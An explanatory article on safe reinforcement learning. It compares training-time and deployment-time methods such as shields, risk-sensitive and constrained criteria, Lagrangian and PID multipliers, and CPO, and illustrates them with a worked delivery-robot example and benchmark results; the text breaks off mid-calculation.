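# Training-time and inference-time safety for reinforcement learning agents

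## Where safety can be imposed on a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. No expert shows it which actions to take. The method suits tasks whose goal is easy to state but hard to reach. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the goal is to take the opponent's king, but the agent has to play to learn which moves achieve it.

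Trial and error raises two safety problems. An agent that learns by trying actions will try some that do damage, and once trained it may still risk disaster because doing so gives a higher average return. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of both problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined it as learning policies that maximise expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is important because many methods protect only one of the two phases.

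### States, policies and returns

Researchers model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), meaning the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" marks an assumption that these chances depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is often a neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of naming one. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards:

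return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reinforcement learning agent is usually trained to find the policy with the highest expected return. García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it does not account for how widely returns vary around their average.

The transition probabilities are initially unknown, so the agent has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-rated action the rest of the time. Training time is the phase in which such experience still changes the policy. Inference time, or deployment, begins when the designers freeze the policy and put it to use. During training, the agent may enter a failure state, such as a crash, because it has not yet learned which actions lead there. After deployment, it may enter one because it meets a state unlike any in its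 training, or because the risky action actually has the higher expected return.

### The ledge example

Suppose a robot makes each delivery either by a long route or along a ledge. Before each trip, it can see whether the ground is wet, which happens on 10% of trips. The long route is always safe and gives a reward of 6. The ledge gives a reward of 10, but on wet trips the robot falls 30% of the time, and a fall gives a reward of 0.

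| | Ledge | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Dry trip (90% of trips) | pays 10, no falls | pays 6, no falls |
| Wet trip (10% of trips) | pays 7 on average, falls 30% of the time | pays 6, no falls |

This is an MDP with two starting states, two actions and one failure state. Each trip involves a single decision, so the return is the payment. On a wet trip the ledge averages 0.7 × 10 = 7, which beats the long route's 6, so the return-maximising policy takes the ledge every time. It averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7 per trip, with 30 falls in every 1,000 trips. A policy that takes the long route whenever the ground is wet averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, with no falls. Avoiding every fall lowers the return by about 1%, but a correctly working learner will still take the ledge, because the only penalty for a fall is the lost fee.

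*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a simulated delivery drone on a grid where wind sometimes pushes it off course. Although the drone received a negative reward for crashing into a building, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, where the risk of collision was relatively high.

Exploration also causes falls. Suppose the robot already rates the long route higher on wet trips but still explores with ε = 0.1. Of the 100 wet trips in a thousand, it chooses at random on 10, takes the ledge on about 5 of those, and falls 1.5 times on average. These falls stop once the policy is frozen and ε is set to zero, so the same learned preferences are unsafe during training but safe at inference.

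### Changing the criterion or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divided training methods into two branches. The first changes the optimisation criterion, which is the quantity the agent learns to maximise. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst outcome. A risk-sensitive criterion balances the expected return against a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the chance of reaching an error state. A constrained criterion maximises return subject to limits on other quantities. A residual group contains a few measures from finance.

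The second branch changes how the agent explores and keeps the criterion the same. Most of these methods use outside knowledge. Designers can start the agent from a rough solution, derive a policy from a teacher's recorded demonstrations, or have a teacher advise the agent as it learns. In a smaller group of methods, called risk-directed exploration, the agent estimates a risk measure from its own experience and uses it to guide exploration.

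García and Fernández acknowledge that the boundary between the branches is a convention. Changing the criterion also changes exploration, because the agent mostly takes the actions it currently rates highest. They therefore reserve the second branch for methods that change exploration but keep the ordinary criterion.

The branches serve different ends, as the ledge example shows. If the penalty for falling is large enough, the long route becomes the best action when the ledge is wet, and the finished policy is safe. But a robot with no other source of information has to fall off the wet ledge to learn that it is dangerous. García and Fernández observe that most criterion-changing methods are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during learning.

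If the payments stay the same but a teacher sends the robot by the long route on every wet trip, the robot learns without falling. However, its criterion is still the average payment, which favors the wet ledge. If the robot discovers the ledge's true average of 7, it will start taking the ledge. Safe exploration alone can therefore produce an unsafe policy. In 2015, García and Fernández suggested combining the two branches, with a risk-aware criterion for the long run and a teacher's help in unfamiliar states, and listed this as open research.

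The field has since leaned towards the first branch. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained criterion, usually a budget on a separate cost signal, as the prevalent formalism of recent years.

### Safe agents and repaired agents

A third option is to let the agent learn without restriction and stop its unsafe actions before they take effect. A shield does this by checking the agent's choices against a safety property and permitting only the actions that pass. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, contrast this with both of the 2015 branches. In their account, methods that act on the training phase aim for agents that "naturally act safely", but typically need known facts about the environment before they can guarantee anything, or else draw on external knowledge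 such as a teacher's advice. Shielding can repair an unsafe agent at inference time alone, by adding a component that takes control when necessary and otherwise interferes as little as possible. They also expect shielding to take less work, since a safety property is usually much easier to satisfy than the main objective.

A shield depends more on prior knowledge than this contrast suggests. Giacobbe and Kroening write that engineers construct a shield from a formal safety property and a model or abstraction of the environment. Complete models were not available for Atari games, so Giacobbe and Kroening used the games' emulator to look ahead. Someone still has to supply information about the consequences of actions. It remains an open question whether a shield needs less of this information, or a kind that is easier to get.

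The contrast between training-time and inference-time safety also conflates two separate choices. The designer can change either the policy or the action the agent carries out, and can make either change during training or at deployment.

| | During training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The policy changes | new criterion; policy learned from demonstrations | no case: the policy is finished |
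| The executed action changes | teacher's advice; shield in the training loop | shield or safety filter around a finished policy |

Teacher's advice belongs in the lower row, although García and Fernández file it under training methods, because a teacher who substitutes a safe action changes what the agent does at that moment. The agent then learns from the result, so the policy changes too. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) drew the connection to shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, writing that a shield can be seen as a teacher that provides safe actions only when absolutely necessary. They designed their shield for both learning and execution, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats protection in both phases as its defining purpose. Repair at inference time is therefore only one of several uses for a shield.

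A shield in the training loop also makes it less clear what counts as the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, the shield is part of the environment, so the agent learns in an environment that replaces its unsafe actions with safe ones. In the second, the shield is part of the policy, often as the last layer of the network, and the learning signal passes through it.

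Either way, the guarantee applies only to the corrected action. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) concludes that a policy trained behind a shield is not itself guaranteed to be safe, so the shield has to stay on at deployment. Suppose that during training a shield replaces "ledge" with "long route" whenever it is wet, and the learning rule credits the reward to the proposed action. Both proposals then earn 6 in the wet, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. If it chooses between them at random once the shield is removed, it falls 15 times per 1,000 trips.

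### How much a guarantee promises

Methods differ as much in the strength of their guarantees as in where they intervene. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels of safety. Let c be a cost that is positive whenever the agent breaks a safety rule.

- **Low expected cost.** The total cost over a run, averaged over many runs, stays within a budget d: E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ d. Brunke and colleagues place this at the lowest level, where a method only encourages safety, together with methods that merely add a penalty to the objective.
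- **Low probability of failure.** The agent respects the rule with at least a stated probability p.
- **No failure at all.** The cost satisfies c ≤ 0 at every step of every run.

A limit on average damage can allow damage to vary widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy task in which each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move right brings neither. Under a strict limit of 5 on damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is also 5, but one run in six has none and about 13% of runs have more than 10.

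The first two levels are still related. If each failure has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, so a budget of 0.01 on expected cost also caps the probability of failure at 1%. Capping the probability at 1% does not keep expected cost within 0.01, because a policy that fails in one run out of a hundred, but fails a hundred times in that run, has an expected cost of 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a limit on an expected sum can imply the probability limit if the signal is chosen suitably, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

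A stated probability is also hard to interpret without knowing what it covers. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, while *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers the chance of staying safe over the whole run. If failures at different steps are independent, a 99.9% chance of safety per step gives a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. On the ledge, the return-maximising robot falls on 3% of all trips, so it would meet a 5% limit per trip. But its chance of falling on a wet trip is 30%, and its chance of at least one fall over 100 trips is about 95%.

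### Safety during learning or only afterwards

Each level can apply to the final policy alone, which is called safety after convergence, or to every intermediate policy as well, which is called safety during training. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for rules that must hold at every step, uses this as its main division.

In practice, methods with weaker guarantees tend to become safe later in training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods which put safety into the objective need no explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about safety from experience. But the agent can then explore any state, including dangerous ones, and is often unsafe early in training. Some update rules limit how far each intermediate policy may exceed its cost budget, but only on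 average. Methods with probabilistic guarantees use a probabilistic model to restrict the agent from early on, but occasionally miss an unsafe action. Hard guarantees during both training and deployment require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. Where no such model exists, Krasowski and colleagues say, provably safe methods do not apply.

A trained policy that is guaranteed to be safe on average can still be unsafe at a particular moment. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Unitree H1 humanoid robot in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They trained its policy with a method that randomly ends training episodes early when the robot breaks a constraint, which discourages violations without ruling them out. On the real robot, the policy alone broke its constraints 10.04 times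 per second. Adding a safety filter that corrected the policy's commands as it ran reduced the rate to 0.80. The test covered only one robot and one training method, and the violations were breaches of set limits, most of which are far less serious than a fall. In simulation, where the filter's model matched the robot almost exactly, there were no violations. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in estimating the forces on the real robot.

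The most demanding combination requires that the agent never fail, starting from the first step of training. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) states that this is impossible to guarantee without prior knowledge of the environment's dynamics, and instead aims to satisfy its constraint at every step in expectation. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to reach the stronger goal. One uses extensive prior knowledge to restrict the agent to safe policies, and the other starts from a single safe policy and permits more policies as evidence accumulates. The second needs less prior knowledge and explores more cautiously. For the delivery robot, knowing only that wet ledges cause falls would be enough, provided that knowledge comes from a source other than the robot's own wet crossings.

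## Changing the objective: worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained learning

The delivery robot crosses the wet ledge because its objective is the average payment, which counts a fall only as a lost fee. Much of the appeal of changing the objective is that it requires no teacher and usually no model of the environment. Most recent work on this approach caps the expected cost of failures, partly because of problems with the older worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria.

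### Worst-case criteria

Under the worst-case, or minimax, criterion, the best policy is the one whose worst run is least bad:

max over π of (min over w of R(w)), where w ranges over every run that can occur under π

García and Fernández explain the criterion with an example that Heger published in 1994. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ, so a risk-neutral agent picks the first. But the first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never returns less than 310 + 2γ. Choosing the second policy lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 266.

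Heger also supplied a learning rule, which modifies a standard method called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s, and after each step moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed. In Heger's version, Q̂-learning, the estimate can only go down:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

The estimates start high, and a single bad outcome permanently lowers an estimate, however unusual that outcome was. This works fairly well on the wet ledge. The robot crosses until its first fall, which cuts the estimate to 0, below the long route's 6, and it never crosses in the wet again. It has learned the policy worth 9.6 per trip after one fall. But if a gust can also blow the robot off the dry ledge, once in a million trips, the robot abandons the dry ledge after the first such gust and earns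 6 per trip from then on.

The criterion leaves out probability, and Gaskett showed in 2003 how much damage this can do. García and Fernández report that Gaskett ran Q̂-learning in a simulated cliff world with random disturbances and found "extreme pessimism", which could do more harm than good. Gaskett's remedy was to blend the best and worst estimates for the next state, so that the agent learns towards the target

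r + γ[ (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ]

With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.5, the agent was as pessimistic as Heger's Q̂-learner but, unlike it, sometimes reached the goal. To reduce this pessimism, Heger proposed ignoring any return with a probability below some α. With α at 1%, the robot's calculation would leave out the one-in-a-million gust but still include the 30% chance of falling in the wet.

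A related criterion guards against a wrong model rather than bad luck. The designer specifies a set P of transition probabilities that might be the true ones, and the agent maximises its expected return under the worst member of P. Suppose the designer knows only that the chance of falling in the wet is between 10% and 50%. At 50%, crossing the ledge returns 5 on average, so the robot takes the long route. If the range were 10% to 35%, the worst average would be 6.5 and the robot would cross. It would accept the risk of falling because the criterion still averages over falls within each model. The designer must also be able to say which models are plausible.

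### Risk-sensitive criteria

A risk-sensitive agent trades return against risk at a rate that the designer sets. The best-studied form applies an exponential function to the return:

maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var(R)

The approximation holds for small β. García and Fernández are inconsistent about the sign of β, but in the formula as written here, a negative β makes the agent risk-averse because it subtracts a multiple of the variance. On a wet trip, the ledge has a mean of 7 and a variance of 21, while the long route has a mean of 6 and no variance. The robot takes the long route when β is below about −0.087. If every fee were ten times larger, the threshold would be about −0.0087, so choosing β sensibly requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

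García and Fernández also note that the best policy may change with the time step even when the environment does not, and that few learning rules for this objective work without a known model. Proofs published in 2012 showed that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem over a set of models.

A simpler objective is E[R] − βω, where ω is a measure of risk, traditionally the variance of the return, a choice borrowed from finance. Variance counts unexpectedly high returns as risk. A third route that paid either 6 or 20 with equal chance, and never caused a fall, would have a mean of 13 and a variance of 49. With β = 0.2 it would score 13 − 9.8 = 3.2, so the robot would choose the long route's certain 6, even though the third route never pays less than that. Variance can also miss danger, since a robot that fell on every trip would have a variance of zero.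 García and Fernández add that variance understates rare, severe losses, and that the optimisation problem is computationally intractable in general.

In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki proposed defining ω as the probability of ending in an error state, which is what the designer cares about. On a wet trip, the ledge then scores 7 − 0.3β and the alternative scores 6, so the robot stops crossing the ledge once β exceeds 10/3. But the agent has to estimate the probability from experience, and García and Fernández point out that it can do so only by entering error states repeatedly.

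Another measure, conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average over the worst share of runs. For a cost X and a level α such as 0.95, the share is the worst 1 − α, and Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, write the measure as

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / (1 − α) )

A robot that always takes the ledge averages 3 falls per 100 trips, but in the worst 5% of 100-trip runs it averages about 6.9. An objective based on CVaR depends only on the second average, so runs outside the tail don't affect it. Because few runs are in the tail, the agent has little data for estimating that average.

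### Constrained Markov decision processes

All the criteria so far squeeze reward and danger into one number. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, keeps them apart. At each step the environment returns a cost c as well as a reward r, for example c = 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent's problem is to

maximise J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]
subject to J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

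In constrained reinforcement learning, a task can have several costs, each with its own budget. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed that the field adopt this framework as its main formalism for safe exploration.

Suppose the delivery robot's budget is 0.01 falls per trip. It always takes the ledge when the ground is dry, and takes it with probability x when the ground is wet.

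falls per trip = 0.1 × 0.3 × x = 0.03x
return per trip = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [7x + 6(1 − x)] = 9.6 + 0.1x

The return grows with x and the budget allows x up to 1/3, so the optimal robot crosses the wet ledge one time in three, at random. It earns about 9.63 per trip and falls an average of 10 times in every 1,000 trips. Over those 1,000 trips, it earns about 33 more units of reward than the robot that never crosses in the wet, or 10/3 units per fall.

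The random choice follows from the formula. Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optima with problems that have several constraints, but the optimal policy in the ledge example is randomised with only one, because neither always crossing nor never crossing uses up the budget exactly. An engineer who doesn't want a robot to choose at random whether to risk a fall can require a deterministic policy, and the best deterministic policy within the budget never crosses in the wet.

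When the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly, using a method that Kushwaha and colleagues describe. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The return is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and the cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x, so the problem is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation that solvers handle well. Its constraints include equations that make the time spent in each state match the flow into it. These equations contain P(s′ | s, a), so an agent without a model cannot write them down and has to approach the same solution by trial and error.

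Designers can easily overlook that discounting gives late crashes little weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to J_C, so a policy can stay within a small discounted budget and still crash late in most runs. Some experimenters avoid this by summing undiscounted costs over fixed-length episodes.

### The multiplier and its oscillations

Most learners handle the budget by turning it into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. The Lagrangian of the problem is

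L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed multiplier λ, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so any standard learning algorithm will do. The multiplier acts as a price on cost. After each round of learning, the algorithm raises the price if the agent has overspent and lowers it if the agent has underspent:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α( J_C(π) − d ) )

Here α is a step size. On the ledge, a wet crossing is worth 7 − 0.3λ and the long route is worth 6. The two are equal at λ = 10/3, which is also the extra reward gained per fall. The robot always crosses if λ is below this value and never crosses if λ is above it. At exactly 10/3 it is indifferent, so the penalized reward does not favor crossing one time in three over any other frequency.

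Suppose that the robot makes 1,000 trips in each round, using the best policy for the current λ, and that λ is updated after each round with α = 10. When the robot crosses the wet ledge, it falls on 3% of trips and λ rises by 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2. When it stays off the ledge, λ drops by 0.1. Starting from 0, λ takes 17 rounds to exceed 10/3, and the robot falls about 510 times in those rounds, where the budget would have allowed 170. After that, λ cycles through 3.4, 3.3 and 3.5, and the robot crosses only when λ is 3.3. It averages exactly 10 falls per 1,000 trips over the cycle, but it falls about 30 times in one round and not at all in the next two. If the designers stop training at an arbitrary moment, they may deploy the policy that falls about 30 times per 1,000 trips.

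Neural networks change more gradually than this robot, but they also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that overshoot and oscillation are inherent to the method. The proofs that it converges to a policy within budget assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

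A designer could skip the updates and fix the penalty by hand, but the right value is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot ignored the boundary and left the safe region very often. With a penalty of 5, it rarely left the region but never learned to earn any reward. The ledge example behaves the same way at penalties of 3 and 4.

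### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to respect the budget, including those before the last. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, changes the policy in small steps and checks the cost of each step in advance. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more return the agent gets by taking action a in state s than by following its current policy there. A matching cost advantage A_C measures extra cost. From the current policy π_k, the next policy is the π that solves

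maximise E[ A(s, a) ]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The expectations use states that the agent visited under π_k and actions drawn from the candidate π, so the algorithm can estimate them without running π. The last line defines a trust region. It keeps the new policy close to the old one by setting a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The limit is needed because the estimates are only accurate near π_k. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent descendant of the method, explains that the estimates match the true return and cost in value and slope at π_k but can diverge from them as π moves away.

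Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that one update can do:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is real but loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so even ε = 0.1 would permit a cost 140 above the budget. A stricter version of the update would keep every policy within budget, as long as the starting policy was, but Achiam and colleagues judged its steps too small to be practical.

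The implemented algorithm makes further approximations. It treats return and cost as linear functions of the network's weights and the divergence as quadratic, solves that simpler problem, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. It computes a new multiplier at every update instead of carrying the old one forward, which removes the lag that causes the oscillations. If no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, a recovery step ignores reward and only reduces cost. In most experiments, the cost also included the agent's estimated chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The agent made this estimate with a model it learned during training, although the method does not formally require predicting consequences.

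Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated point, four-legged and humanoid robots. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and held it there. A learner with a stored multiplier usually finished within the limit but did not always stay within it during training. When its four-legged robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

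### Damping the multiplier

That ranking did not hold in a harder test, Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its simulated tasks, a point, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes among hazards that incur a cost on contact. The hazards move to random positions in each episode, often between the robot and its goal. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement reported that learners with a plain multiplier were "surprisingly better than CPO". Achiam, an author of both the CPO and Safety Gym papers, later worked with Stooke and Abbeel on repairing the multiplier instead.

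Stooke and colleagues recognised the usual update as integral control, a term from engineering for a controller that responds to the running total of past errors. Such a controller keeps pushing until the total comes down, by which time it has pushed too far. In their plots the multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, a typical symptom of a badly tuned integral controller. They replaced it with the PID controller common in industry, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

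λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Δ is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, J_C − d, I is its running total, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost. The constants K weight the three terms. The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, and the derivative term raises it while the cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, measuring the final return and the total cost above the limit, summed over training. Adding the proportional term reduced that total over a wide range of settings and kept returns high. A plain multiplier with a large step size also controlled costs, but it swung between extremes so quickly that the agent could hardly learn the task, and returns fell. The derivative term removed overshoot in the hardest task they reported, in which the Doggo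 robot presses buttons. Adjusting a multiplier works because a network moves only part of the way towards a new best policy at each update. If a robot jumped straight to the best response, as the delivery robot does above, no multiplier rule would settle on one crossing in three.

### When a budget is the wrong limit

A robot that meets its budget exactly will still fall an average of 10 times per 1,000 trips, and one may fairly object that a safety constraint should not allow for disasters. García and Fernández argued in 2015 that constrained criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and that there is no known general way to choose the threshold.

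But many limits in engineering really are budgets. Stooke and colleagues give the example of wear and tear on a robot's parts, where the rate of damage matters rather than any single scrape. If each fall requires a new wheel and the workshop can fit ten a month, an expected-cost budget describes the problem accurately. The objection to such budgets still holds where one failure would kill someone, or where a run can go badly over budget while the average looks fine. Sootla and colleagues built a simulated double pendulum in which good performance and safety conflicted. Two constrained learners, CPO and a multiplier method, kept to the budget only on average, behaving safely from some starting positions and unsafely from others.

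Sootla and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent see how much of its budget is left. They add a number z to the state, which starts at d and shrinks as the agent incurs costs:

z_{t+1} = ( z_t − c_t ) / γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount on cost. Once z drops below zero, a large penalty n replaces the ordinary reward. If z never goes negative during a run, the agent has stayed within budget on that run. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy achieves a finite objective, the optimal policy stays within budget with probability one.

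The two kinds of constraint lead to different policies when the delivery robot has a budget of one fall per 100 trips. The robot that crosses on one wet trip in three averages one fall per 100 trips, but falls two or more times in about 26% of 100-trip runs. A robot that tracks z crosses on every wet trip until it falls, then takes the long route in the wet for the rest of the run. It never falls twice, and its average return over the 100 trips is about 963.2, compared with 963.3 for the other robot. With a budget of zero, the robot that tracks z would never cross in the wet.

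In practice n has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but some runs went over again at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. On a simpler pendulum, tested on 100 runs for each of five random seeds, every run stayed within budget, while some runs of CPO and the multiplier methods did not. On Safety Gym a few runs still broke the limit, and a few cautious ones pulled the average return below that of the multiplier method. A CVaR constraint came fairly close there but failed on a robot-arm task. The guarantee applies only to the finished policy, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training.

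### Returns and violations on Safety-Gymnasium

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of these learners in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. They trained 16 algorithms and set a cost limit of 25 per episode. Their baseline was PPO, a widely used learner with no constraint. Of their 26 single-robot tasks, 20 involve navigating among hazards. For each method, the table shows the number of those 20 tasks on which its average cost exceeded the limit, and the average of its returns relative to PPO's. CPO builds on TRPO, the trust-region learner in the fourth row.

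| Method | Tasks over budget, of 20 | Average return (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 20 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 6 | 0.36 |
| PPO with PID-controlled multiplier | 11 | 0.30 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 12 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 12 | 0.67 |

None of the methods reliably met the budget it was trained to meet. PPO with a multiplier came closest but lost almost two thirds of the return. The results for CPO and TRPO with a multiplier are hard to distinguish, which suggests that the underlying learner accounts for part of OpenAI's earlier ranking. The averages are rough because they combine tasks on which a constrained learner earned nothing with a few on which it beat PPO.

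PID control's poor performance is surprising given the results of Stooke and colleagues. They tuned their controller by hand on a few tasks, and perhaps settings that suit those tasks do not work across twenty. Ji and colleagues did find that PID control made training steadier, with less time spent far over budget. They also found that CPO's costs oscillated less than those of PPO with a multiplier.

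Six other tasks reward a simulated animal or humanoid for running but penalise it for speed. These tasks involve much less randomness, and the constrained learners did far better on them. PPO with a multiplier cut costs by 98% and return by 45%. But TRPO with a multiplier still incurred 2.4 times the budgeted cost on the humanoid task.

Small differences in code matter about as much as the choice of algorithm. On a task where a car has to press buttons, CPO exceeded the budget by a factor of 1.75 in Ji and colleagues' implementation, and by factors of 3.65 and 3.30 in two older implementations. A single published figure for CPO is therefore weak evidence about the method.

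The compromise shown in these 2023 results has continued to motivate new designs. *Embedding Safety into RL* argues that existing CMDP methods either sacrifice reward or allow unsafe training. It reshapes CPO's trust region to contain only policies within budget. In theory, this guarantees that the constraint holds throughout training. The experimental result is weaker, with fewer violations and competitive returns. Because a trust region surrounds the current policy, the agent has to start with a policy that is already within budget.

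### Violations during learning, and what the agent must be told

The benchmark scores measure trained policies, so they give little indication of how much damage the agent did during training. The delivery robot's 510 early falls would not appear in its score. Stooke and colleagues added up the amounts by which the agent exceeded its safety limit throughout training. That total does include the falls, but few comparisons report it.

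Theoretical guarantees of safety during training are rare. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui list 18 representative algorithms that learn under an expected-cost budget by acting in the environment. Only one guarantees safety both during training and after convergence. Five guarantee it only after convergence, and the other twelve, including CPO and the multiplier methods in the table above, have no theoretical guarantee of safety. Wachi and colleagues evidently do not count CPO's bound, which allows violations and applies to the exact update instead of the implemented one.

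These methods require the designer to supply only a cost signal and a budget, not a model of which actions lead to which states, so the same code can train a car, a quadruped and a humanoid. But until the delivery robot first falls, its estimate of the cost is zero, so a constraint on expected cost cannot restrain it.

Setting the budget to zero does not solve this. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran standard constrained learners on Safety Gym with a limit of zero, and none reached zero violations even after training had converged. They argue that an agent that stops having accidents also stops receiving penalties, so it loses what it had learned about the danger and gradually returns to unsafe behaviour.

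Ma and colleagues therefore changed the signal. For collisions they use a safety index that rises before contact:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, ḋ is the rate at which the distance is changing, and σ, n and k are constants to tune. The index is high when the robot is close to the obstacle or approaching it fast. The constraint requires each action to lower a positive index and to keep a negative one from rising above zero, instead of setting a limit on accidents. The agent learns from experience how its actions change the index, so it still needs no transition model. In all of Ma and colleagues' test environments, the trained policies had no violations.

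However, the designer must now also know that distance and closing speed predict collisions, and must choose constants for the index that always leave the robot at least one action that satisfies the constraint.

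## Why an agent with no prior knowledge cannot avoid every disaster

A constrained learner has to take some dangerous actions to learn which ones are dangerous, unless its designer already knows enough to give it a warning signal, as Ma and colleagues did. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández argued in four steps that high-risk tasks require some outside knowledge of this kind.

1. At the start, the agent has no information that separates fatal actions from harmless ones.
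2. It gains such information only from the outcomes of its own actions.
3. It therefore has no reason to avoid a fatal action until it has taken one.
4. Some failures cannot be undone, so the lesson may come too late to be of use.

Suppose the delivery robot starts work on a wet day with two unlabelled routes, A and B, either of which could be the ledge, where it has a 30% chance of falling. If the robot picks A with probability p, its chance of falling is 0.3p if A is the ledge and 0.3(1 − p) if B is. Whatever p is, at least one of these chances is 15% or more. A better learning rule would not help, because the robot has no experience to learn from before its first trip.

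An agent with no prior knowledge can still avoid failure by luck. The robot might pick the long route and never try anything else. It would then never fall, but it would also never discover that the dry ledge gives a reward of 10. Without prior knowledge, an agent cannot guarantee that it will both avoid failure and learn to perform well.

### Proving a ledge safe by crossing it

Suppose the designer wants to show, by trial alone, that the wet ledge causes a fall at most 1% of the time. If the true risk is p, the chance of n crossings without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a ledge with a 1% risk would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

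0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

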